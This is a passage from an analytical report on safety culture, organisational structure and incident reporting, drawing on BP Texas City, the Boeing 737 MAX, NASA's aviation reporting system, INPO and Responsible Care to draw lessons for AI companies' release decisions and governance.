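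Conventional measures of corporate governance, such as the share of company insiders on the board, had little relation to integrity, which suggests that culture matters more than structure. But perceived integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower in publicly traded companies than in similar private ones, and it was also lower where one shareholder owned at least 5%. Guiso and colleagues suggest that share prices are slow to reflect the value of integrity, so executives who want a high share price today will invest too little in it. If so, a company's ownership, which is part of its structure, helps shape its culture.

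### When the same people report the cause and the effect

Most of this evidence shares a weakness. In the 1999 survey, the same employees judged their leaders' ethics and reported how much misconduct they saw. Contented employees may answer both questions more favourably than resentful ones. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can create a correlation where no real connection exists. Suppose half the variation in each answer comes from the employee's general mood and half from what she has observed. Even if the observations are unrelated, the two answers will have a correlation of 0.5.

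Guiso and colleagues found signs of the problem in their own data. Answers to their two statements about integrity had a correlation of 0.91. They therefore controlled for answers to statements that should reflect an employee's mood but not management's integrity, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", and still found a link between integrity and performance. That statement may reflect integrity too, since managers who keep their word may well run safer workplaces. They also took profits and market values from financial data, which an employee's mood cannot distort. But good performance could still be the cause of integrity, because a profitable company can more easily keep its promises to staff.

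Research on accidents has similar difficulties. Researchers use questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how seriously their managers take safety. Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries. But an injury can lower the score, because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their managers' commitment. Frightened employees may also report fewer injuries than they suffer, and minor injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

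Experts disagree about what this research shows. Hopkins (2018), in *The use and abuse of culture*, a talk to safety professionals, quotes a review that found "little evidence supporting relationship between safety culture and safety performance" and called the concept too nebulous to be worth defining. He also cites research comparing countries, in which employees' view of management's commitment to safety affected behaviour and accident rates more than national values did. Both can be right if "safety culture" is too vague to measure but something narrower, such as managers' commitment to safety, can be measured.

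Experiments can avoid the halo effect by randomly varying one factor. Killingsworth describes one in which business students played corporate managers. Each received a memo from the chief executive that praised the company either for doing what it takes to compete or for always doing what is right. They later filed an insurance claim, which they could inflate. Students who believed strongly that business is inherently moral, and who got the memo about competing, were 33 times as likely to inflate the claim as the average participant. Students who thought business less moral rarely inflated it, whichever memo they read. The stakes were imaginary, and so large a ratio suggests that inflated claims were rare overall. Still, the rules and pay had not changed, so a leader's words alone seem able to change how some people behave.

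### Hopkins's case for structure

Hopkins thinks companies waste effort trying to change what employees believe. He defines culture as the way a group does things, because managers can see practices and change them, whereas values are hard to observe and harder to alter on purpose. He also expects values to follow behaviour. When governments made seat belts compulsory, many people wore them only to avoid a fine, but they came to believe in wearing them.

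His main example is punctuality on the railways of New South Wales, where an inquiry into the Glenbrook train crash found that a culture of on-time running had contributed to the accident. The driver had been speeding to make up time. A large organisation sustained that culture. Staff monitored each driver's performance, and top management received punctuality figures twice a day. Supervisors interrogated drivers who arrived late, and in extreme cases fined them or suspended them for the day. By this standard, a company that wants a culture of safety needs people who measure safety as closely, report the results to equally senior managers and attach consequences to them.

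Hopkins also tells a story about Shell, which was having a ship built in a Korean yard with a high death rate. Shell's contract required the immediate dismissal of the senior manager of any area where someone was killed. After the first death and dismissal, he says, behaviour in the yard changed at once. He gives no figures. The method is also limited to events that are hard to hide, such as deaths. If managers lost their jobs over near misses, they would have a strong reason to conceal them.

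Leaders are essential in this theory because they decide what to measure and reward. Hopkins borrows the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's idea that leaders create a culture through what they systematically pay attention to. Their priorities may in turn depend on regulators, shareholders and public opinion. When asked what a safety specialist could do without support at the top, Hopkins told Safety Solutions, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere." He therefore objects to leaders who try to change a culture by campaigning for it without changing the organisation.

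The two sides also use the word "culture" differently. The 2017 review counts policies, lines of authority and performance reviews among the parts of an ethical culture, along with role models and the stories people tell. Under this definition, a finding that culture matters may partly reflect the effects of structure.

### Who reported to whom at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 is one of Hopkins's main cases. Workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to SafetyNow's *Oil Safety Culture & Lessons from the BP Disaster*. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined the safety culture at BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007.

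BP's Texas City refinery had a manager for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, this manager did not report to BP's corporate vice president for health, safety and the environment, and had no formal way to raise concerns with that person. The vice president's office wrote safety standards for BP's sites, but each site managed its own compliance and the office played no part in checking it.

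This arrangement also determined whose approval safety staff needed. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) explains that in a decentralised company, the head of each site answers for production, costs and schedules as well as safety. Some companies try to balance this by having a site's safety manager report to both the head of the site and a safety chief at headquarters. Usually only one of these bosses chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and judges the results, and that boss has more influence. Money is part of the reason, but people also want their boss's approval and want to feel that they contribute. If the head of the site is the one who judges them, headquarters becomes an adviser that the site can consult or ignore.

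At BP, senior leaders' priorities made this worse. According to SafetyNow's summary, the Baker panel criticised the company for putting production targets, operational goals and budgets ahead of workplace safety. Monteiro and colleagues quote the panel's finding that BP's decentralised management system and entrepreneurial culture had given refinery managers wide discretion "without clearly defining process safety expectations, responsibilities, or accountabilities".

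A few months before the explosion, BP had run a programme to change its safety culture. Hopkins, who studied the accident, describes workshops that taught employees to notice warning signs, even weak ones. The employees became good at this and began to report what they saw. But BP had assigned no additional resources to deal with the reports and nobody had the job of responding, so nothing happened and the employees quickly lost faith in the whole approach. The programme may even have done harm by teaching them that speaking up was futile.

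The explosion does not prove that structure was the root cause. BP's leaders chose the structure and decided how much to spend on it, and leaders intent on cutting costs could also have overruled a powerful safety chief at headquarters. Investigators who start from a disaster also miss the decentralised companies that never had one. Monteiro and colleagues accept that such companies can be safe, and argue only that decentralisation makes it more likely that a manager with a production target will eventually make a careless decision somewhere. Their evidence comes from fieldwork at a single oil and gas company, and much of their account of BP draws on earlier work by Hopkins, who co-wrote the paper. BP's later history gives their argument some support. When its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010, BP was still among the most decentralised of the large oil companies, and its engineers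 still worked under line managers who could reject a safety proposal as too expensive before any senior engineer had seen it.

### Who can stop a release, and who would

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigation board addressed this conflict directly. Monteiro and colleagues report that it recommended NASA set up a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would own the technical requirements and be able to waive them, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board took the idea largely from the US Navy's nuclear programme. Such an authority makes decisions, whereas the safety office at BP's headquarters mostly wrote standards for others to follow.

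An AI company faces a similar choice if an engineer finds, two days before a model's release, that the model can help an attacker break into computer networks. Formal arrangements and leaders' conduct affect the company's response in different ways.

| Stage | What formal arrangements settle | What leaders' conduct settles |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer finds the danger | Whether anyone has the job and the time to look | Whether she mentions it |
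| The finding moves up | Who receives it, and whether her boss can block it | Whether that person wants to hear it |
| Someone decides on the release | Who has the power to stop it | Whether that person dares to use the power |
| The company deals with the aftermath | Who checks that it fixed the problem | What colleagues learn from her treatment |

These effects multiply, so whether leaders or structures matter more depends on which is weaker in a given company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff report 90% of the dangers they find, but the person who receives the reports can stop a release in only 10% of the cases that deserve it. The company then stops 9% of the dangerous releases. If better leadership persuaded staff to report everything, that figure would rise to 10%. If the company instead gave the recipient enough power to act in half the cases, it would rise to 45%. BP was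 in a similar position when its culture programme improved reporting at a refinery where almost nobody could act on the reports. Better leadership would help more in a company with a strong safety office but terrified staff.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes two that happened despite internal warnings. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank's leaders wanted growth, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by its depositors destroyed it. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather made the rockets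 more likely to fail, but they could not stop the launch because pressure at NASA and its contractor prevailed.

A company can make culture and formal procedures work together by deciding in advance what will stop a release. Kroll and colleagues observe that a junior pilot's power to override a senior one holds only if the organisation has already accepted a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise people argue the question again each time, under deadline pressure. If an AI company has written down which test result will delay a model, an engineer who objects to a release needs less courage, because she is asking her superiors to keep a promise rather than change their minds. Leaders can still break the promise, but colleagues who know the rule will see them do it.

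### What AI companies have put in writing

Few AI companies have published clear rules about who can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for governance, which covers decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture, was 20%.

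Most companies' policies did not establish roles for people who could contradict a product team. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The policies also did not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and they often used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

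Companies could improve their governance scores more easily than their scores for technical risk analysis. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, but doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would bring it to only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas parts of the science of measuring AI risk do not yet exist. The novelty of AI is therefore not a good reason for a company to lack an internal audit unit.

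These scores measure only written commitments. A company may have good habits that it never wrote down, or it may not follow a policy that scores well, which would be another case of decoupling. The law may also discourage precise commitments. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety policy, so a lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible.

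*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work inside companies on problems such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI products. Awareness of these problems had grown, and the work had become more professional and routine, but the people doing it often lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations. Tools and guidelines spread more easily than the support needed to use them. The idea of decoupling would predict this, since a company can adopt a checklist without giving anyone the time or authority to act on it.

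The review cannot settle whether AI companies would gain more from better leaders or better structures. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning what frustrates people, but they cannot show what would have happened under a different boss or reporting line. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review offers very little evidence about Chinese AI companies.

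Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. A company might, for example, appoint an official critic to challenge its safety claims. But experiments on team decisions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the team sees the dissent as a formality. The critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions, and most of these depend on the organisation's structure. But colleagues will listen only if the critic is sincere and leaders take the criticism seriously.

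A company should not rely on its executives' impressions to judge its culture. The 2017 review reports that top managers usually see their company's ethics more favourably than their staff do, and are often the last to learn of a problem. It recommends that an independent body run the same anonymous survey across the industry and analyse the results team by team. The UK Banking Standards Board, which had 31 member firms in 2017, is one of its models for such a body. Treviño and her co-authors advise against giving regulators the raw answers, because employees and managers would then have a reason to distort them. Staff at AI companies might distort their answers anyway, because many own shares in their employer and a damaging result could cost them money.

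## How did aviation get people to report, and how did its oversight of Boeing fail?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a part in both one of the most trusted reporting systems in any industry and one of the best-documented failures of oversight. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent more than two million reports of hazards and mistakes, often their own, to an agency that cannot punish them. But when Boeing developed its 737 MAX airliner, Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Some of them knew of problems that later contributed to two crashes and did not tell the FAA.

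### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud. Its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's new internal programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, there was no way to pass such a warning to other airlines. AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says instead that United had reported the incident, but the regulator, the FAA, said it did not know what to do with the information.

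The FAA started a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered to waive some penalties, but pilots and others in the industry were wary. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's, explains why in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. He writes that aviation had tried incident reporting since the 1940s with disappointing results, because people hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could discipline or fine them. The FAA's promise did not remove this difficulty, since the agency that received pilots' reports could also suspend their licences.

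The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the programme. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the data to study human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost. NASA brought unions and other industry groups onto an advisory committee from the beginning, and credits them with persuading their members to use the system. Billings, one of the system's founders, recorded that it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. The FAA and others answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70.

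### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, and she may be the only person who knows why it happened. She describes the event on a form, online or on paper, that has an identification strip at the top with her name and contact details.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They first check whether the report belongs in the system. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.

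Otherwise, an analyst may call the pilot for details. NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people, the airline and the aircraft's registration, and an airport may appear in the database only as "ZZZ". Finally, they destroy the original report.

If the report points to a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, but they cannot order a fix. They send bulletins about urgent hazards and notices about lesser ones, and discuss some hazards with the FAA in a monthly call. In 2023, for example, they sent Los Angeles airport a notice about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

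The pilot gets two kinds of protection, and the difference between them matters for anyone copying the system. One restricts how the FAA may use her report. A federal regulation forbids it to use the report, or information derived from it, as grounds for a penalty, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The other applies if the FAA learns of her mistake elsewhere, for instance from a controller. It may still record a violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out conditions under which it will not fine her or suspend her licence:

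- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip is her proof that she filed a report. The FAA narrowed this waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether people who report should escape penalties, and Reynard thinks the original version would eventually have ended the programme. He thinks a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not if the regulator can use the reports as evidence.

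NASA also tries to keep people from deciding that reporting is pointless. When Reynard described the system, each reporter got the strip along with a letter of thanks, new forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a newsletter that retells reported incidents. He expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results.

### Two million reports and no accident rate

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual figure at more than 10,000 a month, although only 8,846 arrived in February 2026. The system has now received more than 2.3 million reports, which have led to more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Just over half of the February reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and 3% came from mechanics.

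The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The agencies have an interest in saying so, but a pilot who lost her licence because of a leaked report would have good reason to complain. People also report for reasons other than avoiding penalties. Linda Connell, the system's former director, told AOPA that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with breaking a rule.

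However, as in the hospital units that Edmondson studied, the number of reports does not measure the danger. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this does not show that each flight became safer. The waiver probably also makes pilots more likely to report mistakes that they think the FAA will notice. Analysts can check a report only with its author. The system also excludes accidents, so it cannot provide an accident rate.

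For the same reasons, nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. Reynard thought it reasonable to believe that it had saved lives, but conceded that one cannot document an event that never happened. The system is useful because it reveals hazards and explains why people make mistakes. A single report that two crews misread the same chart can be enough to get the chart corrected, even if nobody knows how often crews misread it.

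### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new airliner to the manufacturer, whose engineers know the design best. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives could confirm on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs met its rules. Their duty was to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid them and employed their managers.

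The 737 MAX included new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and Boeing did not tell pilots that it existed. In October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

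The most detailed account of what the authorized representatives knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They documented four matters on which representatives failed to act for the FAA:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
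- In 2013, a representative agreed that Boeing should not present MCAS as a new function, which the company feared would increase costs and bring more scrutiny and pilot training.
- In 2016, a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what a faulty sensor would do to it. These problems were central to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the questions, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
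- In 2017 and 2018, a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of conflicting sensor readings did not work, and did not inform the FAA.

The committee acknowledged that some of this silence broke no rule. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, this was means-ends decoupling, because people followed the rules and the aircraft was still unsafe. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Boeing's evidence. Boeing argued that the software's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient proof of safety, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

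Boeing had evidence that its representatives were under pressure. In November 2016 it surveyed more than 520 members of the unit that did the FAA's work. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. They mentioned workload, deadlines and the confusion of having two roles. Asked about the survey at a congressional hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report such pressure. But 29% worried about what would happen to them if they did, so some staff who knew how to report pressure did not feel safe doing it.

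Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company rewarded the chief engineer with stock after the first flight for keeping to the timetable. Production staff were under pressure too. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were bypassing procedures, and recommended temporarily halting production. He waited more than five weeks for a meeting. By his account, when he said at the meeting that the military would stop work in such conditions, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems contributed to either crash, but his experience would have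 given his colleagues little confidence in reporting problems.

A representative who did go to the FAA could not count on its support either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. The FAA also had the same problems of fear and futility as Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff from early 2020, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

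### Reform, and a "disconnect" that outlasted it

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened certification and ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency issued a policy in September 2022 to protect manufacturers' employees who do the FAA's work from interference by their employers. Boeing reorganised the unit so that ordinary managers had less influence over it.

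The review panel, which included experts from NASA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, reported in February 2024. According to Koenig's (2024) summary for the Associated Press, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers over safety culture, and employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. It also found that frequent changes to safety procedures and training confused staff. When the panel reported, Boeing had had almost five years since the second crash to persuade its employees that things had changed.

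The panel also found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish members of the unit through their salaries or their place in the order of layoffs, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). An employee might notice only that her raise was smaller than a colleague's, and would struggle to prove why.

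In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one. Changing how managers treat inspectors who delay deliveries is harder than accepting recommendations. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included an alleged case from the months around the panel's report, in which a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged not to meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. Alternating lets the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's, which it could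 not do when the company did all the checking or none.

### Who has power over the person reporting?

NASA's system and Boeing's unit both asked people to report bad news, but exposed them to very different risks.

| | Pilot reporting to NASA | Boeing employee acting for the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the bad news | An agency that cannot punish her | Colleagues and managers at Boeing, and the FAA if the employee goes further |
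| Who knows her name | NASA, until it returns the strip | Everyone involved |
| Who controls her pay and career | Her airline, which NASA does not tell | Boeing, whose product the report may delay |
| What she may have to admit | Usually a mistake that is over | A fault in a product her employer wants to sell |
| Who can act on the report | The FAA, airports, airlines and manufacturers | Boeing, or the FAA by withholding approval |

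Boeing could not have solved its problem by copying NASA's reporting form. An engineer who refuses to approve a design has to do so openly, and so few people knew about the 2012 simulator test that even an unsigned report about it would have pointed to them. Such people need their pay and careers protected, so someone outside the project must decide both. Similarly, when an AI company invites outside evaluators to work in its offices, it matters who pays them and who can remove them.

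NASA's system also provides only part of accountability, because nobody there questions an airline, judges its conduct or imposes a penalty. The system passes information to bodies that can do these things, on condition that they do not use it to punish the source. This arrangement is sensible for honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against a company that knows about a hazard and decides to accept it.

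### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Several writers have proposed a similar system for AI. Wei and Heim (2026) examine the idea most thoroughly in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares incident reporting in nine American industries. They call NASA's aviation system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, modelled on the one for aviation, but a neutral operator was evidently not enough without the industry's support. Only 23 of some 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

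Wei and Heim expect AI companies to be reluctant too. The companies compete fiercely and already share little information about their models and training data, though investigators might need it to understand an incident. Aviation incidents also happen within one industry, whose members largely agree on what a near miss is. A general-purpose AI model may cause harm in a bank, a hospital or a private home, where the people who notice may not know which model was involved. Experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident when Wei and Heim wrote. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry, and on a close relationship between regulator and industry. Wei and Heim worry that such closeness could let AI companies capture their regulator, which is an understandable concern after the 737 MAX.

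The FAA could offer pilots something valuable because it controlled the licences they needed to work. AI engineers need no licence, and usually have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. Even if a government promised never to penalise an engineer for a mistake she reported, she might stay silent to protect her job or her shares. Removing her name would help less than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. If only six people saw a worrying test result, their employer could soon guess who had reported it.

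Governments have so far relied more on mandatory reporting. By November 2025, China, the European Union, South Korea and California had adopted rules requiring companies to report some incidents involving general-purpose AI. Experience with data breaches suggests that such rules can work if legislators define the duty carefully. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where American states made companies report breaches to the state's attorney general. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. An AI company could similarly use a vague definition of a "serious" incident to avoid reporting.

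Mandatory reports mostly cover serious harm, but near misses are much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They suggest that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible may require separate systems, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that might fine them for those mistakes. An AI regulator could require reports of serious incidents and leave voluntary reports of near misses to an agency without enforcement powers. Public databases of AI incidents are open to anyone, but they lack industry support and often contain too little information to explain what went wrong. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known database come from civil society, not from the companies whose staff see the near misses.

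## How well have nuclear power and the chemical industry policed themselves?

The nuclear power and chemical industries each began trying to police themselves through an industry association after a disaster had damaged every company's reputation. US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO has a good reputation, even with the government regulator. Responsible Care has a mixed record at best, and several studies have found that its members did no better than other companies, or did worse.

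### Inspection by one's peers

INPO has its own inspectors and borrows experienced staff from its member companies. A team visits each plant about every two years, watches people work and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the report to the company but does not publish it.

The rating influences utilities mainly because other chief executives see it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the heads of nuclear utilities meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about INPO's plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

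A bad rating can also cost money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own cover, so each owner has a financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

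INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO normally keeps its findings from the public and tries to resolve problems directly with the company. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

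In Bovens's terms, the forum is a group of chief executives who understand the business and can embarrass a colleague, but it is not fully independent of the companies it judges. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities, who choose the institute's president. Outsiders also can do little to check INPO's work. A campaign group sued for access to INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them confidential. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it leaves the public to judge INPO by its reputation and the absence of accidents.

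### Why the utilities submitted to it

The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. It draws on well over one hundred interviews and describes safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling. Rees argues that practices changed because utilities came to believe that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere, so a careless company endangered all the others.

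Shared danger alone might not have been enough. King and Lenox take three further conditions from Rees's work. There were few companies, so each could watch the rest. Regulation reduced competition, since most utilities sold electricity in their own territory at prices that state officials approved. The NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that ignored its peers.

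The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the third condition mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. Embarrassment in front of other executives did not move the company's leaders while the reactors were still earning money. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top leaders left within months.

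INPO's share of the industry's improvement is hard to measure because every utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes any safety culture to stronger enforcement and to protest movements, whose activists learned to find each plant's faults. INPO's methods were also good for business. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told him that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that followed INPO's advice could therefore hope to recoup the cost, which is not true of every safety measure.

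### Responsible Care

The chemical companies' problem was public opinion. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have a waste-reduction programme, for example, but let each company decide how much waste to cut.

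Member companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

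King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report, and covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a factory of a given type and size would normally release in each year, and scored each factory by the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions.

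Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' annual progress. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The pace increased after 1990, but mainly among non-members.

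King and Lenox argue that membership helped companies hide poor performance. If outsiders cannot tell who follows the codes, a dirty company gets the same good reputation as a clean one and has less reason to spend money on pollution control. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of decoupling, and here a trade association provided the façade. King and Lenox admit that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

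### Later studies disagree about accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Because companies choose whether to join, they tried to correct for differences between members and non-members by using characteristics that predict membership but should not affect a given plant's pollution.

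*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. Responsible Care membership reduced them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Comparing members with non-members that looked similar also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by pushing companies to join Responsible Care. That is debatable, because a company under pressure from environmental inspectors may also start maintaining its valves better.

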